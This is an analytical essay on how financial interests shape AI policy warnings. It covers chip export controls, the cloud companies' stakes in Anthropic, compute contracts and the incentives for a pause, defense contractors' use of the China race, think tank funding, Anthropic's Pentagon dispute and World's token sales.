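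The case for controls is that China's labs have talent and money but not enough good chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said so in 2024, and as a Chinese executive he had no obvious reason to make American policy look good. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) raises the concern that if democracies held back, they would just leave AI to authoritarian governments. Controls also make caution easier, because a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer before a rival catches up.

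Huang argues that a ban gives Chinese chip makers such as Huawei a large market with no American competition, that they can spend the proceeds on better chips, and that programmers in China will learn to write software for those chips instead of Nvidia's. The controls are also hard to enforce. In his opening remarks, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

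The case for chip export controls depends heavily on timing. Suppose China needs eight years to make enough good chips of its own. Someone who expects AI to become dangerously powerful within three years should want controls now, since they would slow China during those years, while someone who expects gradual progress over decades should worry more about creating a strong competitor. Huang and Amodei disagree about how powerful and dangerous AI will soon be, so they would probably disagree about controls even if neither had a financial stake.

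Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he demonstrates. A slightly better model doesn't automatically produce military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors.

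### Cloud companies on several sides at once

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. All three also train models that compete with Anthropic's. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites an Amazon filing that recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mostly from its Anthropic stock. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, about half of which it paid to Microsoft, one of its investors.

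These interests conflict. If the public came to fear a particular lab, a cloud company's own models might win customers, but its shares in the lab would lose value and the lab might rent less computing. A legal limit on the size of models would hurt the cloud company as a developer, an investor and a supplier. One would therefore expect cloud companies to say little about loss of control and to avoid calling the labs they supply reckless, and Google's opposition to SB 1047 fits this expectation.

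Chip exports allow a more specific prediction, because cloud companies buy chips and so compete with Chinese buyers for them. These companies should favor export rules that put American customers first but oppose rules that restrict where they can build data centers. Microsoft took both positions in 2025. In February its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to loosen global limits on chip exports that had made it harder to build data centers in friendly countries. In November the company publicly supported a clause in a defense bill that would have made Nvidia serve American customers before foreign ones. Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff that it also supported the clause.

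Congress removed the clause. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* attributes the removal to industry lobbying, and describes China as a "useful bogeyman until Big Tech is interested in selling Beijing its wares". That explanation fits Nvidia, but two of its biggest customers were on the other side. Microsoft's positions also have a reasonable justification, since someone who owns no shares could want to sell to allies but not to China.

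The cloud companies probably can't dictate what Anthropic says by voting their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that mostly belongs to "strategic business partners" and normally carries no votes. Google's stake is limited to 14.99% and Amazon's to 12%, though each can waive its limit. Any pressure is more likely to come through their computing contracts.

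### How the contracts bind a lab

A data center takes years to build, so its owner wants a customer to promise payment in advance. Anthropic's contracts with the three cloud companies set a minimum it must spend whether or not it uses the capacity. A lab that promised Google or Amazon $10 billion on these terms and used only $6 billion would still owe the other $4 billion. The table combines figures from Zinner and from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

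| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
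| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic's commitments of all kinds totaled $900.9 billion by November 10 and run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of this covers arrangements that are cancellable or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build.

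Anthropic's customers have made few promises in return. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Buying too little capacity is also expensive. When demand exceeded its long-term contracts in the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing at much higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending was one of the main reasons for the loss. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is weak.

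Many loan agreements also contain a cross-default clause, which treats a missed payment to one lender as a default on the loan from another. A borrower who misses a $1 billion payment may then have to repay $20 billion immediately, because every lender can demand its money.

Even without such a clause, one bad year could cause Anthropic trouble with several partners. Google has offered it up to $20 billion in further financing but can defer the part tied to revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom, which leases it equipment, accepts up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period". Over three years, with interest added quarterly, $10 billion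 of rent would grow to $13.1 billion at 9% and $14.7 billion at 13%. A fall in revenue could therefore cut off some of Anthropic's financing just when it needed more. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how large a fall that would take.

### Whether the debts discourage a pause

A rough calculation shows how a pause might affect Anthropic's finances. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before it raised $81.3 billion from its listing, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. Suppose it stopped improving its models but kept selling the ones it has. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, it would have roughly $50 billion left at the end of 2030 after meeting those commitments, but before paying salaries and all other expenses. If half of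 the revenue disappeared, the money would run out in late 2029. Canceling some contracts would help in both cases.

A lab that pauses alone could lose customers to better models within weeks and would still owe its suppliers. If every lab pauses, its revenue is less likely to fall, because customers have no better model to switch to. Large commitments to buy compute should therefore make a lab much less willing to pause alone but only somewhat less willing to support a pause that binds every lab.

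Anthropic's record fits this. Its September 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, three months after signing the Microsoft contract, and signed the Google and Amazon contracts in the following two months. As the debts grew, its calls for a collective slowdown became stronger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

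But a lab with no debts could also have weakened its promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Google and Meta also weakened their pledges, although both have advertising businesses to cover their costs. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that Anthropic weakened its promise in several steps, each at a higher valuation, but its valuation was rising throughout those years anyway. Anthropic's original policy, written long before it owed hundreds of billions of dollars, already let it revise its commitments if other developers refused to match them.

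A leading lab also has a commercial reason to want a collective slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and rules that slow everybody down tend to preserve the leader's position.

No public evidence shows that a lab rejected a pause because of its compute contracts, but the contracts do limit which pauses it could afford. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably a deal with China. Amodei objects to a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be made safe. He may be right, but his company would also find it very hard to pay for a pause of many years.

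However, a slowdown need not leave the chips idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs move computing from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. In its example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a lab's computing to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. A lab could pay its suppliers this way if customers wanted that much more of its existing models at a good price. Anthropic's scramble for short-term computing suggests that some of that demand exists, though probably not enough to nearly triple its sales right away. Larsen and Dean estimate that their plan, starting in January 2027 with a 15% cap, would delay an explosion of self-improving AI by about a year.

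## Defense contracts and the danger from China

Fear of China can make a chip maker lose its Chinese customers, but a company that supplies the US military has none to lose. Legislators vote more money for military AI when they think China is catching up, and some of it goes to the companies that warned them. Scale AI prepares training data for AI models and also works for the Pentagon. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, it took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post with the headline "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code underneath linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning.

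### How the warnings began

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build an AI industry worth $150 billion. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. The State Council also listed a lack of high-end chips among the reasons China lagged. Some Americans saw the plan as the start of a new technological contest, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), and the plan's wording gave them good reason to.

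Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American companies soon used China's plan. The defense contractor Booz Allen and CSIS, a Washington think tank, sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the AI competition with China to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while Facebook was courting the Chinese government. The payoff model could explain the change if Facebook had given up on the Chinese market, but China had also released its plan in the meantime.

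Sam Altman made a similar argument to US intelligence officials in 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman made this argument well before OpenAI had any military contracts or defense income.

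Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became its chairman. The other members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud division, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. Both companies sell computing services to the government. In its 2021 final report, the commission wrote that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

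Schmidt was investing in the industry that the commission wanted the government to fund. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, and that he had not publicly disclosed them. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. He had a conflict of interest even though he was already a multibillionaire and may have cared more about being right about China than about the success of a startup or two.

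### Palantir, Scale AI and Anduril

Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and companies. Anduril, which Palmer Luckey co-founded in 2017, builds drones and other autonomous weapons. The table lists what the leaders of Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI have said about China, alongside some of the companies' military contracts.

| Company | Statement about China | Military contract |
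|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Alex Karp, chief executive: either "we own AI" or China and Russia do | Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years (2025) |
| Scale AI | Alexandr Wang, then chief executive, to a House subcommittee: China spends three times as much on AI as the United States | Pentagon deal worth $249 million (2022) |
| Anduril | Luckey opened a 2025 TED talk by describing a surprise Chinese invasion of Taiwan | Marine Corps contract for defenses against drones, worth up to $642 million over ten years (2025) |

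All three companies stress China, as the payoff model predicted for defense firms. But sellers also tend to talk about whatever worries their customers. Palantir started in 2003 with tools for finding terrorists, when terrorism was the US government's main fear. In 2018 the Pentagon announced that competition with China and Russia had replaced terrorism as its main concern. If contractors then adopted their customer's language, money shaped what they said, but they didn't invent the danger.

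In a review of academic and policy writing about an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that government officials and policy commentators largely drive the idea, because they see AI as key to national security. Some of the critics they reviewed say the idea also serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defense contractors. Politicians of both parties use the same language even though they have no contracts to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

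The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI had pushed for an increase, citing China. But Russia invaded Ukraine and ChatGPT came out during the same years, and either event could have persuaded legislators to spend more even if the companies hadn't pushed for it.

Palantir may soon provide a better test because its sources of income are changing. In the third quarter of 2026, its sales to American companies exceeded its sales to the US government for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*). Its total revenue that quarter was $2.3 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*), or about $9.2 billion a year at that rate. Even if the Army spent the full $10 billion evenly over the ten years, it would supply only about 11% of that revenue.

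The payoff model's prediction that a defense firm would talk less about China once its civilian sales outgrew its military ones now looks too simple. Palantir can still earn as much as before from fear of China, even if that money is a smaller share of the total. Its emphasis should shift only if its commercial customers respond to a different danger. A researcher who wants to test this should start counting Karp's statements about China now, before the outcome is known.

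### Who uses the idea of a race

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China between 2017 and 2025, in advertisements, policy papers, congressional hearings and elsewhere, and which policies the companies were promoting. Liu's Transformer article is largely based on the paper.

Companies have cited the danger from China in support of very different requests. Palantir and Scale AI wanted a larger military budget. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risk, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Anthropic cited China to argue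 for chip export controls, while Nvidia cited American leadership to argue against them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Companies that mostly wanted lighter regulation also warned about the danger from China, so defense contracts can't be the main source of these warnings. An investor can also profit from them without selling anything to the military. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay warning that the free world's survival depended on beating China to advanced AI. He then launched a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. He published his warning before he started the fund, but he now has a financial stake in people continuing to believe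 it.

This research documents how companies argued, but not how much of their talk about danger concerned China. Liu quotes examples, but nobody has counted all of the companies' statements or compared them with those of similar companies that had nothing to gain. The figure of 30 mentions is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the administration had asked for advice on keeping America dominant in AI, and a response would naturally mention America's main rival. Liu also accepts that some people who warn about China are true believers with legitimate concerns.

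Transformer also has a financial stake, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two research organizations that Liu says helped shape the US policy of containing China. Liu criticized ideas that the funder's grantees had promoted, which is some evidence of independence.

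Ó hÉigeartaigh's harshest claim is specifically about the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance through it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as calling this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Liu gives several reasons to doubt that China is in such a race. China's main AI strategy, called AI+, doesn't mention superintelligence or AGI, and its latest five-year plan includes only a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing into one project. The Chinese lab Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

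However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government with a secret program would also leave it out of its published plans, though it would have trouble hiding the data centers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Their warning could then come true partly because they gave it, which would make them look farsighted.

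### The reply that the danger is real

There is direct evidence of China's military use of AI, so doubts about a race to superintelligence don't apply to it. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report, examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. It estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about twice what the Pentagon requested for 2021, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Wang's claim that China spends three times as much may be too high, but China is a real rival in military AI.

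People who fear China have an obvious reason to work in defense. An engineer who expects a war over Taiwan will be more willing to build drones for Anduril than one who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Luckey had already sold Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, to Facebook for about $2 billion, so he didn't need a Marine Corps contract to live comfortably. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the laboratory that designed America's first nuclear weapons.

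This selection effect also makes it hard to interpret what lab founders say, and biographies can't show how strong it is. Luckey's fortune makes greed a less likely reason for founding Anduril, but he now owns part of a company whose value depends heavily on military budgets. Asking people who depend on defense money helps show whether it also changes what people say.

### Think tanks that take defense money

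Researchers have studied how nuclear weapons policy research is funded. For their 2022 study, *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed the funding of 45 of the world's top foreign policy think tanks and interviewed dozens of think tank staff and grant managers. All 45 think tanks acknowledged money from companies that make nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Egeland and Pelopidas summarize the study in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*.

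The interviews revealed three ways funders affect what think tanks publish. Funders rarely censored work, but one analyst's whole project ended after a major funder intervened. Self-censorship was much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and several feared that bold disarmament proposals would scare off funders. Egeland and Pelopidas think the third way, selection, matters most, because funders choose which people and questions to fund.

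According to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023), an analyst recalled in an interview that pressure from a funder had steered a report away from criticism. Staff were told "Don't talk about government militarism" and were directed to write about what terrorists were doing instead. This is a single anonymous account, but the selection of like-minded analysts can't explain the change in emphasis, because these analysts had wanted to write about something else.

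A grant manager at a company that helps produce nuclear weapon systems admitted, with nothing to gain by doing so, that the company was "not that interested" in the research it paid for. It wanted a better brand, and it hoped think tanks would hesitate to say anything harmful to its interests.

All 45 think tanks took the money, so Egeland and Pelopidas had no unfunded group for comparison. Analysts may also hold back for fear of losing access to officials or annoying colleagues, and an unfunded group would have shown how much they hold back for those reasons alone. Most of the think tanks didn't disclose exact amounts, so the study can't show whether larger donations have larger effects. Egeland and Pelopidas worry mainly about the effect on the whole field, and they don't accuse every funded expert of biased work. Pelopidas's research program takes no money from the nuclear industry or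 antinuclear activists.

*Big Ideas and Big Money*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, introduced a database of what 50 leading American think tanks received from governments and large defense companies. Between 2019 and 2023, the defense companies gave at least $34.7 million. The largest recipients were the Atlantic Council ($10.2 million), the Center for a New American Security ($6.6 million) and CSIS ($4.1 million), the think tank behind the Atlantic article with Booz Allen. These figures are minimums because many think tanks report donations only in ranges, and Quincy used the low end of each range. Quincy's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) extended the count to 75 think tanks, which received $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024.

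Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* reports that the Center for a New American Security received $250,000 from the United Arab Emirates in 2016 to write a report on drone exports. The Emirates wanted to buy American armed drones. The think tank then published a second report suggesting that America's reluctance to sell drones drove countries such as the Emirates to buy from China. The argument may have been correct, but the danger from China supported the policy that the Emirates wanted, and the Emirates had paid the think tank for related work.

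Quincy is not neutral. It says it aims to "expose the dangerous consequences of an overly militarized American foreign policy", and it publishes Responsible Statecraft. It wrote that nothing in its database implies causation, yet it suggested in a 2026 press release that the donations "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the war against Iran. Three of the institutions it criticized for promoting the war disclose no donors, so the database can't link them to any contractor. The database also omits donations from foundations and individuals, which Quincy said it lacked the resources to analyze. Quincy's own early money came from foundations linked to George Soros and Charles Koch.

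### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI signed contracts of the same size that summer. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of its Claude models, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this wording from a court opinion.

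In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

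Within hours of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept people responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose, so its limits relied more on existing law. Altman soon conceded the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

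Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 a panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, ruling that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed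 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this prediction on the full court's reversal of rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which had put its revenue at $14 billion a year in February. Even if paid in a single year, the contract would have added only 1.4%. The supply-chain label was a much larger threat because it also restricted other defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic told a court in March that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. Pentagon officials had threatened to apply the label before Amodei refused, so he knew roughly what he was risking. The relevant measure is the loss he expected, as with Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

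Refusing also had commercial benefits. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic markets itself to businesses as the careful lab, and many of its researchers might have left if it had given in. Nobody outside the company knows whether Amodei expected these gains to cover the losses. Refusing for the publicity would have been very risky, however, because the government was threatening to cut the company off from a whole industry.

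The dispute counts against one of the payoff model's predictions, that a defense supplier would keep quiet about its own systems acting outside human control. Anthropic was a defense supplier, and it risked that position partly to keep its models from being used to act outside human control. It also kept warning about China after it lost the Pentagon's business, with Amodei still calling for export controls in November. Defense income therefore can't be sustaining those warnings, though Anthropic still benefits when its Chinese competitors lack chips.

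Comparing Anthropic's statements since March with those of OpenAI, Google and xAI is a poor way to measure how a defense contract affects a lab's emphasis. All four started with contracts of the same size, but Anthropic lost its contract over positions it was already prepared to insist on. The Pentagon selected its suppliers for their positions, much as the funders of nuclear think tanks select their experts. As a result, Pentagon officials are now less likely to hear about the dangers of autonomous weapons from their AI suppliers.

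## Tokens: crypto projects and the dangers of bots and centralized AI

Unlike a defense contractor, which earns money when a government buys something, a crypto project can create tokens before it has any paying customers, keep some for its founders and sell others to people who expect demand to grow. World, the iris-scanning project that Sam Altman co-founded, warns that bots will overrun the internet. Projects such as Bittensor and NEAR warn that a few companies will control AI, and offer networks that no single company owns.

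### How a token pays its founders

Creating a token costs almost nothing, so founders' earnings depend on how many tokens they keep, when they may sell them and at what price. World, then called Worldcoin, launched the WLD token on July 24, 2023 and set aside 25% of the supply for its developers, investors and a reserve, after promising to limit that share to 20%. According to CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023), the project raised the share because building the network was more "complex and costly" than expected.

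At the launch-day price of $2.76, these 2.5 billion tokens were worth $6.9 billion on paper. At most 143 million tokens could circulate at first, and 100 million of those were on three-month loan to trading firms. Insiders held over 17 times as many tokens as could circulate, so they could never have sold them all near that price.

Insiders also could not transfer any tokens for the first year, according to Biometric Update's *TFH and Worldcoin announce extensions, but not to lofty signup goal*. WLD peaked in March 2024, four months before that restriction ended, and by April 2026 it traded about 97% below its peak, according to BeInCrypto. In July 2024 Tools for Humanity, which develops World and has Altman as its chairman, extended the lock-up on 80% of its team's and investors' tokens from three years to five. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Surges 15% as Investor and Team Lockup Extended*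 (2024) reported that the price rose from $2.147 to $2.457 on the news, presumably because fewer tokens would reach the market soon.

Index.vn (2026) reported that from July 24, 2026, about 1.3 million insider tokens would become sellable each day. The Block's *Grayscale could take Worldcoin to Wall Street after ETF filing* put the value of all circulating tokens at $1.3 billion that month, or roughly $0.34 each, so the daily batch was worth about $440,000. If fear of bots raised the price by 10% for a month, insiders who sold every batch would make an extra $1.3 million in total. World's insiders don't have a few large release dates, as Anthropic's staff do, around which a researcher could look for suspicious warnings. A researcher could instead look around the dates when the project itself sells tokens.

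Fear of bots is only loosely connected to the price of WLD. WLD is not equity, and World Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the network, plans to charge apps a fee for checking users and spend it on running the network. An app could need the checks without anybody needing the token. The price therefore depends heavily on whether traders expect World ID's popularity to make WLD popular too.

### From free money to proof of being human

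World first proposed to give every person on Earth a free share of a new cryptocurrency. *Crypto project Worldcoin wants to give you coins* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2021) described the iris scan as a way to stop anyone from claiming twice. According to StatNano (2022), Altman told Wired that the coin could one day share out the enormous profits of advanced AI. The founders hoped to use it for a universal basic income, meaning regular cash payments to everyone, which many people in Silicon Valley favor as an answer to automation. The AI danger the project addressed at this stage was therefore job loss.

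Crypto prices then slumped, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) wrote that the excitement about AI gave Worldcoin "renewed purpose". In March 2023 the project launched World ID, which lets other apps check that a user is human. Alex Blania, a co-founder of World and the chief executive of Tools for Humanity, told CNN that bots could sound like a "cute little problem" but that ChatGPT had brought a fundamental shift. *Introducing Worldcoin* (Blania and Altman, 2023), the launch letter published that July, put telling humans from AI ahead of basic income, which it still mentioned, but only as something the project might eventually make possible.

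To get a World ID, a person looks into the Orb, a sphere about the size of a soccer ball. *How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the Orb photographs the iris and face and produces a 12,800-digit code. World uses the code to check that the person has not enrolled before. Blania told IAPP's 2025 privacy conference that World splits the data so that no single database holds it. The person's phone stores the World ID, which can show a website that an account belongs to a unique human without revealing who it is. A passkey proves only that somebody controls a device. But a World ID can't prove that its owner wrote what the account posts, since a verified human can still paste in a chatbot's text.

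This history fits the payoff model, which predicts that when a project finds a new use for its token, it will talk more about the danger that use addresses. Identity checks also have potential paying customers, which a basic income does not. But ChatGPT did make convincing bots cheaper, so even a project without a token would have had good reason to change its message. World had also needed to tell people apart from the beginning, so it didn't invent the scanner to profit from fear of chatbots.

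### Warnings beside token sales

The table sets some of World's statements about AI beside events that affected the token at around the same time.

| Date | Statement | Token event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The launch letter promises a reliable way to distinguish humans from AI online | WLD launches the same day |
| May 2025 | World's technology will become more necessary in the age of artificial general intelligence | World sells $135 million of WLD to investors |
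| October 2025 | AI will generate 90% of internet content by 2026 | A listed company, Eightco, had begun stockpiling WLD the month before |
| April 2026 | Proving that one is human could become "a basic human right" | World announces that it will release new tokens more slowly, weeks after a $65 million sale |
| July 2026 | Trust online is "on the verge of breaking" | World Foundation sells $52.5 million of WLD |

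The July 2026 warning appeared in the press release announcing the sale, so the timing was deliberate in that case. NFTgators' *Decentralised ID Protocol World Raises $135M to Support U.S. Expansion* likewise reported the May 2025 sale alongside World's claim about why people would need its product. Any company raising money explains why customers will want what it sells, so the pairing doesn't show that World exaggerated or that the warnings raised the price.

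Where the two events were separate, their timing is even weaker evidence. World's product is meant to keep out bots, so the project talks about bots constantly, and almost any token event will fall near some warning. Token events can also coincide with each other misleadingly. On July 24, 2026, the sale became public just as the daily release of new tokens fell by 43%. The project had written that reduction into its contracts in advance, to take effect on the third anniversary of the launch, so the overlap is not good evidence of a coordinated attempt to lift the price.

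Some of WLD's largest recorded price moves followed news about OpenAI, Altman's other company. Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Altman’s role ‘not expected to change’ at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin*, reported that WLD fell almost 10% when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then rose almost 40% as the board considered taking him back. In January 2026 it rose 27% after Forbes reported that OpenAI was developing a social network for humans only, according to Biometric Update's *World token surges but biometric social media network is mostly more noise*. The second case suggests that traders respond to expected demand for human verification, although the news that moved them was about a possible customer rather than a warning about AI risks.

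If warnings about bots reliably made WLD valuable, its insiders should also have done better. World had hoped to scan a billion people but had verified about 18 million by July 2026. *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* (Gil, 2026) reports that Tools for Humanity was laying off staff that June. A more careful test would compare how often World issued warnings in the weeks before each sale and in ordinary weeks, then do the same for identity companies that have no token. If World and those companies warned more at the same times, news about bots would probably be the reason.

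Some of World's claims deserve skepticism on their own merits. The 90% figure comes from a World post quoted in Biometric Update's *Tale of two platforms sees Sora flood web with deepfakes*. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published a similar figure in 2022, but as an estimate of how much online content *might* be synthetic by 2026, and World turned that possibility into a forecast.

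Endorsements also need checking for financial stakes. The July 2026 press release quotes Tom Lee, an Eightco board member, who calls World's technology one of the most important building blocks for verifying digital interactions. Eightco held nearly 302 million WLD, about 8% of those in circulation, and was among the buyers in that sale. Eightco (2025) also lists World Foundation among its investors. Lee may be right about the technology, but his company had a large financial stake in others agreeing with him.

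### Altman on both sides

The best-known charge against World came in 2023, when Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told Fortune that one of Altman's ventures "manufactures a problem, and the other sells a solution". The timing of OpenAI's products has kept the charge relevant. In October 2025, World was warning about deepfakes just after OpenAI's video generator Sora had reached a million downloads in five days.

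Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, replied in April 2026 that Altman's two roles were "the absolute opposite" of a conflict of interest. According to Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026), Traina argued that Altman saw early that AI would make it hard to know who is real, and helped build a remedy that any company can use, whether or not it makes AI. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, answered that people will distrust a solution from someone who helps create the problem.

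Renieris's wording goes too far if it means that bots exist because of OpenAI. Other companies make models that can imitate people, and spammers were faking accounts long before ChatGPT. But Traina's reply doesn't remove the conflict of interest, which exists even if Altman foresaw the problem and means well. Opening the system to every company might increase the conflict, because wider use could make WLD more valuable.

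It is unclear how much Altman stands to gain, since Tools for Humanity declined to say how many tokens he received (Weiss, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin token nears $350 million market cap*). He has no equity in OpenAI, so he could profit more directly from fear of bots through World than from fear of extinction through OpenAI, though his statements about extinction get far more attention.

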